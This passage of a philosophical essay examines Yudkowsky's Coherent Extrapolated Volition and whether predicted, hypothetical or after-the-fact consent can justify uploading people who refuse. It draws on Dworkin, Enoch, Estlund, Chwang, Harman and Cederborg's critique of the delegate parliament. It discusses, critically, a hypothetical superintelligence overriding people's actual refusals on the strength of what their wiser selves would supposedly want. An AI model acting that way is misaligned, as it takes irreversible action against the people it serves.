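Yudkowsky also defends the possibility that people may sometimes affect one another "even without the consent of the affected", calling it "a deep fundamental of human existence". His main example is a six-month-old baby. An AI that extrapolated the baby's mind in isolation might find no wish to become an ordinary human adult, because only the parents have that expectation. Following the baby's volition could turn the baby into something very strange and leave the parents bereft.

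This is a good reason not to treat every mind as if it were alone. But an exception for babies, who cannot refuse anything, would not cover an adult who understands what uploading is and says no.

### The libertarian's question

In the questions at the end of the paper, Christian Rovner says that it does not sound right for CEV to be able to coerce individuals. Yudkowsky had admitted there was "a real possibility" that, if 80 per cent of humanity's wiser selves formed one bloc and 20 per cent another, the larger bloc would vote to disenfranchise the smaller, or make sure that its members also grew up selfish.

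Yudkowsky told Rovner that an AI could learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, and that a particular right might lose out if most people's wiser selves did not recognise it. He asked whether Rovner wanted a small minority's idea of a right to have power over everyone else. "Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner replied. Yudkowsky answered that this would already commit humanity to one kind of society. When Rovner said that libertarianism means not imposing on others, Yudkowsky asked him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

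Yudkowsky's underlying reason for preferring a collective procedure was that it could later decide to give every person a separate sphere that nobody else may enter. If the programmers began with separate spheres, nobody could redesign the rules that divided them, and any error in those rules would last for ever. He said he would have advocated an individual procedure if it could be changed into a collective one but not the reverse. He also conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to allow for coercion. If he later turned out to belong to a libertarian 5 per cent and had thrown away the chance to free humanity, he would accept it as "better than being dead".

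This is a strong argument about institutions, but for a person who refuses to be uploaded, the irreversible step is the upload itself. An AI that leaves the Amish alone now can still upload them later if everyone's wiser selves insist, but if it starts by destroying their brains, a later vote for individual rights will come too late for them. The caution that led Yudkowsky to a collective procedure therefore also seems to favour a temporary rule against making irreversible changes to people who refuse them.

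He would probably have resisted even that. He expected humanity's wiser selves to adopt some kind of bill of rights, but would not write one himself because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. A temporary rule could also do lasting harm, since some of the people it protected would die waiting. But they would have refused rescue, as an informed patient may, whereas someone uploaded by mistake would have lost everything through another party's error.

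### How a refusing minority would fare

Yudkowsky writes that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent, so CEV is not a simple majority vote. He gives no formula, but a made-up one could multiply each group's percentage by the strength of its preference, from 0 to 10, and by that preference's clarity, from 0 (completely muddled) to 1 (completely clear).

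| | Percentage of people | Strength | Clarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yudkowsky's case: in favour** | 60 | 2 | 0.5 | 60 |
| **Yudkowsky's case: against** | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90 |
| **Upload everyone: in favour** | 95 | 2 | 0.5 | 95 |
| **Upload everyone: against** | 5 | 10 | 1 | 50 |

With these figures the 10 per cent win, but the 5 per cent lose even though they care as strongly as possible. Counting a "no" double would raise the 5 per cent's weight to 100, just enough for them to win. If the majority's strength rose from 2 to 3, its weight would be 142.5, and doubling would no longer be enough.

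The result depends mainly on how much the majority cares what happens to people who refuse. Most people who want to upload themselves may hardly mind whether the Amish join them. If the strength of their preference were only 1, their weight would be 47.5 and the refusers would win without any special rule. But the majority might care a great deal out of kindness, as Corbin did when he called it criminal not to keep scans of everyone. This kind of weighing procedure protects minorities from weak preferences, but not from the strong preferences of sincere paternalists.

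A more basic problem is that the weights apply to what people's wiser selves would want. Suppose the AI predicts that four out of every five refusers would change their minds if they knew more. It would then count only 1 per cent of humanity against uploading, with a weight of 10, and add the other 4 per cent to the majority in favour, even though they were still saying no.

### Whose judgment the AI would follow

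About six years after the paper appeared, several writers on LessWrong argued over this substitution. One defended CEV by saying that if many people told the AI that conquering death was not a high priority, it would work out that they would think otherwise if they knew more and reasoned better, and would set about conquering death. The writer who had started the argument found this frightening, and wanted the AI to ask people why they felt as they did instead of ignoring what they said. This writer added that if the AI needed to know what humanity would want in a thousand years, it could wait that long and ask.

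The defender replied that the AI would only replace a person's present judgment with the one that the same person would reach if wiser, and would have no judgment of its own to impose. The defender added that, without such an AI, the way to deal with someone who did not want to conquer death would be to send them to LessWrong to learn to think rationally and then ask again. Another participant pointed out that somebody else would send the same person to church.

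That objection identifies a real weakness, because "wiser" is not a neutral standard and different teachers would lead the same person to different conclusions. Yudkowsky answers in the paper that the AI must start from each person's own idea of wisdom and extrapolate from it. This keeps the programmers from choosing the outcome. But the order in which someone learns things may affect what they conclude, and a person who has refused to begin the process has not chosen any of the ways it could go.

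Asking people also has a value that prediction lacks. Among humans, Fred's disagreement settles the matter because he has heard the argument. In the paper's answers to questions, Yudkowsky says that a CEV should not argue with humanity or even display its reasoning, because people ought to invent their own philosophies. He says they need a CEV that will "shut up and help". He denies that it would have any moral authority, and says he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. This respects people's independence of thought, but someone who refuses may go on disagreeing without ever hearing the argument that the AI has accepted on their behalf.

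Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, criticized the proposal on related grounds. He objected that the AI would calculate a "final" volition in advance, and preferred a continuing interaction between a superintelligence and humanity. He also doubted that the calculation would produce an answer, because any prediction of the future is a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and humanity may not share any wish across the whole range.

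The word "final" is somewhat unfair, since Yudkowsky did not expect people to use CEV forever and hoped they would eventually grow into voting directly. On convergence, he argued that enemies' hatreds cancel each other out while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up, and that many other disagreements rest on mistakes of fact. If humanity still wanted nothing in common, he thought the AI should fail visibly and do no harm. Hibbard replied that a project that safely shuts itself down does not stop other people from building a superintelligence by different means. He thought the paper's advice to stay out of politics made this problem worse.

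Continuing interaction would serve people who refuse much better than a single calculation would, because they could say no at every stage. But Hibbard's own plan was for the AI to recognise human happiness, combine everyone's into one measure and learn to increase it over the long term. An AI that measured only happiness would have no reason to treat the humanoids' operation on Sledge as a harm.

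### Fanatics at the bargaining table

Yudkowsky's later account gives minorities a better chance than the invented formula does. Arbital suggests that people's wiser selves might bargain through delegates in a kind of parliament, an idea Bostrom proposed in 2009 for a different purpose. Delegates with limited influence could use much of it on the questions that matter most to them. For instance, since few people would gain much from hurting animals after a superintelligence arrived, even a small group strongly opposed to it should be able to prevent it. People who refused uploading could presumably use their influence the same way.

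In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) showed that this arrangement could also give a tiny group of fanatics enormous power. The delegates in Bostrom's parliament must bargain as if a lottery will settle the vote, with each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. No lottery takes place, but the expectation of one determines what each side will accept.

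Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible, and the other 99 per cent agree on a good future. Suppose also that each person in the majority values the good future at 1, the fanatics' future at −100, and no future at all at 0. For them, a lottery with a 99 per cent chance of the good future and a 1 per cent chance of the fanatics' future is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. The majority would rather have no future than face the lottery, so the fanatics can demand almost everything in return for giving up their 1 per cent chance. If the torments they prefer are bad enough, they can even make the majority agree to some lesser torment.

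Cederborg thinks dropping the lottery would not solve the problem, because any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. The underlying fault, in Cederborg's view, is that individuals have no real influence over which preferences about themselves the AI adopts. Cederborg believes every AI that simply does what a group wants has this fault. To correct it, Cederborg proposes that the AI consider a preference about a person only if the preference expresses concern for that person's well-being, or if that person would approve of the AI considering it.

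The rule would stop the fanatics, but because of its first condition it would not stop paternalists. Den Otter wanted to freeze unwilling relatives out of concern for their well-being, so the AI could take that wish into account however firmly they objected. To protect people who refuse, the rule would have to require their actual approval even for kindly meant changes to their bodies or minds. A test of whether they "would approve" again depends on what their wiser selves would want.

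In a signed note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted that Cederborg had given more than enough reason not to start from the lottery. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He did not address Cederborg's broader claim about individual influence in the note. According to Cederborg, nobody had noticed the flaw for more than a decade, and successfully launching that version would have been far worse than extinction. An off switch would have been valuable in that case, provided the Last Judge understood what the delegates had agreed to.

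### Where CEV stands in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky still treats CEV as an ideal, but not as something to build now. Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a very powerful AI. According to Arbital, the first such system should carry out some limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, and people might agree to try CEV with their second. The more pessimistic 2023 note says that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of present intelligence to attempt, even with a long time to think about it.

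Yudkowsky took a similar view in a forum discussion in late 2025. An alignment researcher, who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had compared the CEV of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, with that of a median human. The researcher thought the choice would be close but would probably have picked Claude. Yudkowsky put the model at no more than a millionth of the way to matching the human. He added that nobody has a machine that could carry out the extrapolation, and that nobody could safely test one on AIs too weak to be dangerous.

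If he is right, anyone who claims today that people would accept uploading if they were wiser is a human guessing about other humans. Under Yudkowsky's 2004 rule, if an informed person still disagrees with that guess, their disagreement settles the matter.

By 2026, writers on LessWrong often used "CEV" outside any plan to build an AI, to mean what an idealised version of a single person would want. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, argued that even most people we consider evil would, after enough reflection, create a world full of flourishing beings. Habryka reasoned that much of what dictators do serves to keep them in power, and would be unnecessary if their power were secure. One commenter, Thane Ruthenis, rated Putin's control of a superintelligence as worse than human extinction. Ruthenis argued that cruelty might survive reflection, and that a religious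 zealot might still want a hell even after ceasing to believe in God.

The two sides disagree about what reflection does to people, and nobody has evidence from a mind that has been through it. More important for consent, Habryka concedes that a ruler who hated a man called Bob might torture him forever, and that the future could still be good overall because one victim, or even thousands, would weigh little against a universe of happy people. This does not make torturing Bob permissible, even if it may be a reasonable way to compare a flawed future with an empty one. A procedure that adds up everyone's wishes can produce the same kind of result without a dictator.

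## Whether consent that a wiser person would give can replace a refusal

An AI that followed CEV would act on decisions nobody has made. Philosophers have argued about whether such decisions can justify anything since 1971, when John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice for their society while ignorant of their own tastes, talents and convictions. He used the principles they would choose as a standard for judging real institutions. Ronald Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, objected that no one had ever made this agreement and that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

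Suppose two people playing poker discover mid-hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to abandon the hand. The other refuses because he knows he is about to win. He would surely have agreed to abandon such hands if someone had raised the matter before the game, but Dworkin denies that this commits him to anything. The imaginary agreement only draws attention to a different argument, that abandoning the hand is obviously fair. If the player could answer that argument, the agreement would give him no further reason to abandon the hand.

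Dworkin also describes a man who would sell his painting for $100 on Monday because he doesn't know it is valuable. On Tuesday he learns its value. A court could not make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday.

The painting example is a weaker objection to CEV than to Rawls. The owner would have agreed out of ignorance, whereas CEV relies on what people would decide if they knew more, so a defender could say that the example supports following the better-informed decision. The poker game is a closer parallel. If an AI tells a woman that a wiser version of her would accept uploading, she can ask why. The answer might be that the upload really would be her, or that she would be happier. She can assess those arguments, and if she has a good reply to them, her hypothetical agreement gives her no further reason to accept.

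Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent matters when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have agreed to a transfusion, "he has lost nothing by not being consulted", because he was already disposed to agree when the doctor acted. But a patient who is awake and refuses a transfusion does lose something if the doctor gives it anyway.

### Whether the reasons do all the work

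In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) sets out two general objections to hypothetical consent and then defends a limited role for it. The first objection, from Dworkin, is that consent is a power that has no effect until somebody uses it, just as water that would have been available under other conditions does not relieve a person's thirst.

The second objection is that hypothetical consent is superfluous. Applied to the unconscious patient, it runs as follows.

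1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of certain reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

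Enoch accepts the first four steps but not the last. He compares the patient's hypothetical consent to solubility. Several physical structures might make a substance soluble in water, and a biologist explaining what it does in a cell may need to know only that it dissolves. Similarly, the patient might have agreed out of fear of death, obedience to doctors, love of life or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible whichever reason she had, then what matters is that she would have agreed.

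This answer works well when we imagine that the patient was awake or knew some fact. Enoch thinks it may fail when we imagine that she was rational, because asking what a rational person would accept already involves asking which reasons are good. This is a problem for appeals to a "wiser" self, since a wiser person usually has better judgment as well as more knowledge.

### Sovereignty and nonalienation

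To answer the first objection, Enoch asks why actual consent matters, and finds two reasons. He imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. He is touched, but if he insists and she still won't pass it, she offends against his autonomy, because it is his body and his decision. This is so even though salt has nothing to do with his deepest values. He calls this first reason *sovereignty*, meaning that a person has the final say. The second is *nonalienation*, which is being treated in line with one's own deep commitments.

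Five imaginary patients illustrate the difference. All need a blood transfusion to survive. Two are awake and refuse it, one because she is a devout Christian Scientist and the other because he is terrified of needles. Two more have the same attitudes but are unconscious. The fifth is also unconscious but would have been glad to receive the transfusion.

Enoch thinks doctors may treat the fifth patient, and also the unconscious man with the fear of needles, although he would have refused if awake. Treating the unconscious Christian Scientist seems more troubling. She too would have refused if awake, and we may suppose that neither of them would refuse if fully rational, so these facts don't explain the difference. Later feelings don't explain it either, because she would still be a harder case even if her faith allowed her to be perfectly happy about the transfusion afterwards.

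He explains that the Christian Scientist identifies with her refusal and wants to act on it, whereas the man would like to be rid of his fear. Treating her is "an assault on the self" in a way that treating him is not. The table shows which concern counts against giving blood to each of the four reluctant patients.

| | Fear the patient would like to lose | Commitment central to the patient's life |
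|---|---|---|
| **Awake and refusing** | Sovereignty | Sovereignty and nonalienation |
| **Unconscious and never asked** | Neither | Nonalienation |

Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation, because what people would agree to can reflect their existing commitments, but it cannot satisfy the concern for sovereignty. If a decision belongs to someone and she has made it, it doesn't matter that she would have decided otherwise under other conditions. In Enoch's example, a composer seems to have made a mistake in her score. An editor who corrects it in her absence may be respecting her authority over the music. But if she is present and insists that it isn't a mistake, an editor who changes it can at most claim to be serving her deeper aims.

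Georgette Malette differs from the unconscious patients in the table because she had used her final say in advance by signing a card. Enoch is unsure how doctors should treat an unconscious believer who is deeply committed but would give in to the wish to live. Malette's doctor thought she might have given in too, but because of her card, the doctor did not have to guess.

A man might refuse uploading because he dreads being shut inside the scanner, a fear he wishes he didn't have. A woman might refuse because living and dying in a human body is central to who she is. Uploading her would be a worse wrong than uploading him, but he still has the right to decide, even if others predict that he would agree if he were calmer. That prediction would matter more if he were dying in a coma and had never said anything about uploading.

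This does not make every refusal absolute. Enoch is confident that no hypothetical consent could make sex permissible in the face of an actual refusal, but he isn't sure whether doctors may give blood to a conscious patient who refuses it. A transfusion differs because the patient's own good is a powerful reason for it. Defenders of forced uploading could claim the same. However, a transfusion leaves the patient with the same body and the same life to run, while uploading changes everything over which she has the final say. The Ontario court was also firmer than Enoch in upholding a patient's refusal of blood.

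Enoch is much less hesitant about politics. A dictatorship that governed by everybody's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship, and he finds it "entirely ludicrous" to force a policy on opponents while insisting that their deeper commitments support it. An AI that predicted everyone's wishes perfectly would therefore address only one of the two concerns.

Predicting that a wiser version of a woman would choose uploading is different from predicting that this wiser version would want people to upload her while she was still saying no. A man who regrets turning down a job need not wish that someone had forced him to take it. Enoch uses the second kind of prediction to explain why hypothetical consent fails for sex, since a person's ideal adviser would presumably want others to respect an actual refusal. He doubts that the adviser would always want this for other intrusions on the body.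 Still, anyone who relies on the wiser self has to consider whether it would want the refusal overridden, and an AI that only predicts which option people would choose has not done so.

### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors regularly use hypothetical consent under the substituted-judgment standard. When a patient has lost the capacity to decide, whoever decides for her tries to choose what she would have chosen. In *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025) discuss Brudney's recent criticism of this practice.

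Brudney compares two Jehovah's Witnesses, one who has been devout for many years and one who converted recently, is not particularly devout and has belonged to several faiths. Both would refuse blood if they could answer, so under the usual standard neither should receive it. Brudney thinks the prediction that he would refuse is close to decisive for the first man but may count for rather little for the second. Its weight depends on how long the patient has held his values, how well they fit together, how far he has reflected on and affirmed them, and how committed he was to them.

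Moore and colleagues worry that hospitals have come to apply the standard too crudely. Other commentators complain that it gives a false sense of accuracy and certainty about what patients would have wanted. Brudney also suspects that staff and families sometimes rely on the prediction because it makes a hard decision easier.

None of this weakens a refusal by somebody who can speak. If the recent convert woke up and competently refused blood, doctors could not overrule him because he had changed religion too often. The criticism does count against appeals to a much wiser self. If a predicted choice deserves weight because it expresses values that a patient has held, examined and lived by, then a choice that depends on values she has never held deserves much less. A defender might reply that good reasoning from her present values would lead her to that choice. In that case, someone should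 at least be able to start explaining the reasoning to her.

In *Normative Consent and Authority*, Estlund makes a similar distinction between two kinds of hypothetical consent. In his example, surgeons could stop a disease by removing the fingers of a comatose man's left hand, which would end his career as a saxophonist. If they leave the fingers, the disease will spread and he will never sing again. The surgeons should look at what this man actually believes and wants, because he would have decided on that basis. The people in Rawls's theory, by contrast, have aims that Rawls gave them. Estlund thinks the first kind of hypothetical consent may have a real connection to a person's will, and that the second has none.

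### Whether it could be wrong to refuse

Estlund's own theory is more threatening to people who refuse, because it can apply to someone who was asked and said no. Philosophers agree that consent can be void, for instance when it was obtained by threats, and Estlund asks why refusal should always be valid. His subject is authority, which he defines as the moral power to require people to do something by commanding it. He argues that if it would be wrong for a person to refuse someone's authority, the refusal is void, and the person is under that authority just as if they had agreed. He calls this "normative consent".

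In one of his examples, Jen has told Len that she will help him clean the garage on some Saturday soon. Len asks her to follow his instructions in the garage tomorrow. If she has important plans, she can decline. If she has none, she may be morally required to agree, and if so, she must follow his instructions even if she refuses.

Enoch thinks this theory is especially open to the earlier objection about superfluous reasons, because asking what a morally good person would accept already brings in the moral reasons. Estlund answers that a fact can have deeper causes and still be part of an explanation. Refusals normally protect people from authority, so if Jen's refusal has failed, that helps explain why she is bound. This is a fair reply, but Jen will still want to know what made her refusal wrong, and most of the case depends on the answer.

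A single adult who refuses uploading for herself seems to wrong no one. But a dying father whose small children have nobody else might wrong them by refusing if he could survive as an upload. A duty to become posthuman would make every refusal wrong, but its defenders would first have to show that such a duty exists.

Even then, Estlund's theory would probably not permit anyone to upload the father by force. He describes a neighbour who won't let you fetch your dog from her yard, purely out of spite. She acts wrongly, but if the dog is safe and will soon come out, you may still have to stay off her property. A person who withdraws consent to sex out of spite may also act wrongly, but the partner must still stop. Estlund suggests that people have a stronger interest in being free from interference than in being free from duties. He admits that he has not explained exactly which wrongful refusals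 still bind others, or why.

The theory is more useful for changes to the shared world. Suppose a new technology lets anyone make a deadly virus at home, and a fair and competent authority bans some of the equipment. The ban might still bind a man who rejects it because he never agreed to it, since his refusal would endanger everyone else. Normative consent could support rules that protect people from one another without overriding anyone's refusal to be uploaded.

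### When informed wishes conflict with actual ones

*Hypothetical Approval in Prudence and Medicine*, a 2007 paper by Egonsson, is about people whose actual preferences differ from the ones they would have if they were informed and rational. In matters of self-interest, Egonsson finds it unclear what people gain when others satisfy a preference they don't have. In euthanasia and compulsory psychiatric care, Egonsson finds it unclear whether acting on such a preference would be right, and doubts that any of these problems has a simple solution.

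Suppose a patient wants to live, but would want to die if she fully understood what the next few months will be like. Hardly anyone thinks a doctor may therefore kill her, but if informed preferences could replace a refusal, it is hard to see why not. An upload that destroys the brain can't be undone either, so irreversibility doesn't set killing apart from it.

Many philosophers have nevertheless used informed preferences to define what is good for a person, since people may want the wrong thing by mistake, as Fred did when he asked for box A. In the simplest version, a person's good is whatever he would want if he knew everything relevant. But as crazy88 and a co-author explain on LessWrong, someone who knew everything would not want to look up the time of a film, although the ordinary person may need to. Peter Railton's version therefore uses what the fully informed person would want his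 ordinary self to want, which makes the informed self an adviser.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. Crazy88 and the co-author set out four of his objections.

- A person's outlook changes over time, so there would be many fully informed versions of her, and they might give conflicting advice.
- Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may spoil a person's judgement of another. The adviser could perhaps live each life in turn, forgetting the earlier ones, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it.
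- This process might drive the adviser insane.
- An adviser used to near-perfection might think the ordinary person better off dead, much as people might look on their own lives after severe brain damage.

The last objection is the most important for uploading. An adviser who had experienced far better lives might think little would be lost by ending a human one. That judgment might reflect what the adviser had become used to, so it would be poor evidence that the woman's own life was bad for her.

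Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarises a further objection that Connie Rosati raised in 1995. A person may be unmoved to learn that her fully informed self wants something for her, because that self is "not really her". Shemmer adds the case of an informed self who converts to a religion and wants the ordinary person to convert as well. The facts permit the conversion but do not require it. It would be unreasonable for the ordinary person to convert merely because her informed self had.

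In defense of CEV, Crazy88 and the co-author point out that it would use the informed self as evidence about what is good for people and would not have to define their good that way, so a reasonably accurate answer might be enough. They think a parliament of several versions of the same person would escape Sobel's first three objections, though not clearly the fourth. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, likewise notes that Sobel's argument fails if the judge is allowed to make some mistakes. Allowing mistakes is reasonable when the judge only gives advice, because people can ignore advice that seems mistaken. It is much less reasonable when the judge's answer overrides a refusal, because the person harmed by a mistake then cannot avoid it.

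Sobel himself still defended informed desires. Enoch had argued in an earlier paper that if our desires make things good for us, we have no reason to prefer improved versions of them. In Enoch's analogy, charging a watch's battery makes sense only because the correct time does not depend on the watch. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of what their options would be like. Someone comparing flavours of ice cream might clean her palate between tastes so that her preferences are a better guide to what she likes.

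The answer is convincing for ice cream because the taster stays the same after cleaning her palate. It is less convincing when only a mind that has outgrown the tastes in question can absorb the information.

### Three possible judges

Suppose Clara refuses to be uploaded, and someone claims that a better judge would accept it on her behalf. The judge might be Clara if she knew one more fact, a greatly enhanced Clara, or a different being.

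A version of Clara who differs only in knowing one more fact has the best claim to speak for her. Clara might refuse because she wrongly thinks the scan is painful. Learning that it isn't would change her beliefs about the means but not her aims. In Enoch's version of Mill's damaged bridge example, the man about to cross shares no language with the person who knows the danger. It may be permissible to hold him back until an interpreter arrives, because he would surely agree if he knew.

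But this authority lasts only until somebody can warn him. Once Clara knows that the scan is painless, her actual answer replaces the prediction. The bridge case also justifies only a delay, since the man can cross later if he still wants to. Even if there were no time to explain, the case would support postponing an upload but not rushing one.

The enhanced Clara knows far more, but it is less clear that she speaks for Clara. Her opinion has some weight if it follows from commitments that Clara already has. It loses weight as her values change and as her answer becomes harder to predict (Yudkowsky's measure of spread) and to explain (his measure of distance). Shemmer proposes a useful limit. The ordinary person need not understand the advice herself, but someone she has good reason to trust must in principle be able to see why she should accept it. Shemmer says that advice beyond this limit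 "becomes an imposition".

Clara might object that the enhanced woman is somebody else. But according to Shemmer, Rosati allows that an informed self can have authority without being strictly the same person, provided that it answers the concerns that led someone to seek a better-informed view. This may give an enhanced self authority over a volunteer who wants to know what that self would think and resolves to follow it, but Clara has not asked for that opinion or agreed to be guided by it.

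The third judge is a superintelligence that decides for itself that uploading would be best for Clara. It may understand her health and happiness far better than she does, but its opinion is not her consent, even hypothetically, because neither the decision nor the values behind it are hers. If the superintelligence instead reports what Clara would say under better conditions, it is only predicting the answer of one of the other two judges. Its accuracy would remove doubts about the prediction, but would not give that answer any more authority over her.

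The enhanced Clara could also come to resemble this third judge. If enhancement replaced most of what Clara cares about, the resulting opinion would not be much more hers than a stranger's, even though it began with her brain. When Clara lacked only one fact, others could check what she would say by asking her. To ask the enhanced Clara, they would first have to enhance her against her will, and any approval she then gave would come too late to be permission.

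## Whether approval after the change can justify it

Since the 1970s, some philosophers have argued that consent given only afterwards can justify interfering with a person. On this view, an enhanced Clara's approval would not come too late. Den Otter relied on the same idea when predicting that relatives frozen against their will would be thankful.

The idea began as a justification for restricting children. Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972) describes such a restriction as "a wager" by the parent that the child will later see its wisdom. Dworkin called this future-oriented consent, and he meant it partly as a limit on parents, who should not impose what a child would never come to accept. He did not extend it to adults. Some philosophers had argued that adults are often irrational too, so overruling them only carries out their real will, but Dworkin saw nothing to gain from disguising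 interference this way. The clearest adult case in his essay involves consent given beforehand, when Odysseus orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas to be released.

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, applied the idea to everyone. Her test requires actual consent but allows it to come after the interference. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes her conditions: the person must consent beforehand, consent afterwards, or be disposed afterwards to consent when asked or when given some relevant information. According to Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, Carter excluded later consent that the interference itself had caused, for instance by brainwashing people, distorting their desires or keeping information from them.

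### Chwang's defence of later consent

By 2009 few philosophers took the idea seriously. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) tried to revive it with roughly the following argument.

1. Consent given before an act can make the act permissible.
2. It does this because the person does not mind the act, and so gives up the right to press charges or demand compensation.
3. People can take the same attitude after the act.
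4. The serious objections to later consent apply equally to earlier consent.
5. So later consent can make an act permissible too.

The second step separates consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws a man's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The man may be very glad about it afterwards and still demand payment for his ruined belongings. Consent can also come without gratitude. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked permission only later, and Chwang didn't mind, though he had no wish to be cited. This weakens den Otter's prediction, because a relative might be thankful to be alive and still think that den Otter had wronged him. On Chwang's account, that relative has not consented.

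Most of the paper defends the fourth step. One objection is that a person might be struck by lightning before giving the expected consent. Chwang replies that beliefs about earlier consent can also be wrong, as when someone tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient agreed to an operation she had refused. Both kinds of consent are open to bad luck if we judge people by the facts, but not if we judge them by what they could reasonably believe. Another objection is that people may change their minds repeatedly after the act. But they may also change their minds before the act, and the latest opinion is not always the best one, since a sober "no" yesterday may count for more than a drunken "yes" today.

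Brainwashing is a harder case. Chwang thinks a person's opinion before being brainwashed clearly counts for more than their opinion afterwards. But children raised in a cult may never have had an earlier opinion. For them, Chwang discounts the later approval if the process that produced it bypassed their own reasoning. He admits he has not worked out which processes are acceptable. Sledge's approval is easy to discount on this test, because his contentment came from the humanoids' surgery. The test's implications for uploading are less clear, because an uploaded Clara might reason perfectly well from values she had acquired inside the machine.

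The last objection Chwang considers is about a man who rapes women because he correctly expects that they will not mind afterwards. Chwang suggests that our intuitions about this case may be misleading, but then grants that the man acts wrongly. He explains that in matters as intimate as sex, a refusal outweighs consent given at another time. This also explains why someone who agreed to sex yesterday can still refuse today, while someone who has contracted to sell a record collection has less freedom to back out.

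Chwang does not say what makes sex special, but the reason would probably also apply to a procedure that scans, and perhaps destroys, a person's brain. If so, even this defence of later consent gives almost no support to uploading people who have refused.

The second step is also doubtful. People who consent beforehand decide whether something will happen, but afterwards they can only decide how to respond. A woman who decides not to sue a burglar, for example, has settled what he owes her, but he still broke into her house. Husak's *Paternalism and Consent* gives the example of a man whose wife leaves him and who later marries someone he loves more. He may come to think his first wife did him a favour, but if the division of their property depended on whether he had consented to the separation, she could not claim that he had.

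Husak also doubts that later approval is necessary. A father who withholds ice cream until his four-year-old eats some vegetables is justified even if a bus kills the boy before he is old enough to have a view. Later approval is therefore probably not a form of permission. It may still be evidence that a change was good for someone, and defenders of transformation could cite it for that more modest claim.

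### How a change can produce its own approval

*Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) retells a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini family. When the clown was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically, and as an old man he blessed his father for it. The father could perhaps have predicted this gratitude, since he might have been glad of the same treatment himself, but hardly anyone would conclude that he was right to break his son's legs.

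Howard also discusses an example from Rawls in which a psychiatrist gives a patient a treatment that changes her philosophical beliefs. The psychiatrist justifies the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it, but she will be glad because she has had the treatment. That explains her approval without justifying anything. But Howard thinks we shouldn't dismiss every approval that an interference helped to cause. A girl whose parents make her practise the piano may come to love music because of the lessons, and she can then give good reasons for loving it. All our values have causes, and many of those causes are things other people did to us.

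Harman (2009) gives a more precise account of the problem in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*. Her main example is a couple deciding whether their deaf baby, Stevie, should have a cochlear implant. They have deaf friends who value their lives and would not want to have been cured. The couple predict that without the implant, Stevie will grow up to be a happy deaf man whose character has been greatly shaped by his deafness. They expect to love him as he is and be glad they didn't give him the implant, and they think he will probably be glad too. They conclude that they should not choose the implant.

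Harman thinks this is bad reasoning, although the couple's later gladness would be reasonable and would not rest on any false belief. She compares it with her decision to work on a paper one evening instead of going to a film. She knows she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and this is a good reason to think that she should. She will be glad because working was the better choice, whereas the couple will be glad because they love the particular man Stevie has become, and they would feel this even if the implant would have been better for him. While Stevie is still a baby, that man does not exist for them to love, so their future preference gives them no reason to share it now.

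Harman assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which Howard and many deaf people dispute. Howard agrees that the couple's argument fails, but he thinks the problem is that they have considered only one future. If Stevie had the implant, he and his parents would probably be glad of that too. Howard thinks parents should compare the child's likely attitudes in all the relevant futures.

The same comparison makes it much less significant that Clara is predicted to approve of being uploaded. An uploaded Clara may well be attached to the person she has become, but an unchanged Clara of eighty might be just as glad that nobody uploaded her. Greater enthusiasm from the upload would not strengthen the case. Harman describes a woman who can barely cope with her four children and knows that she should not have a fifth. If she has another child, she will love it intensely and be passionately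 glad that it exists, whereas if she doesn't, she will be only mildly satisfied that she was prudent. The stronger feeling comes from love and does not show that she should have had the child.

### Wants that adjust to what is possible

People may also approve of a situation because they cannot change it. In a fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used this story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that change to fit what a person can get. Someone who has lost any chance of a better life may stop wanting one, and their contentment is then poor evidence that they have lost nothing.

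This idea is easy to use unfairly. According to Harman, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes criticises people who dismiss deaf adults' satisfaction with their lives as sour grapes. Harman avoids this criticism because she accepts that their preference can be entirely reasonable, and denies only that it shows what parents should choose for a baby.

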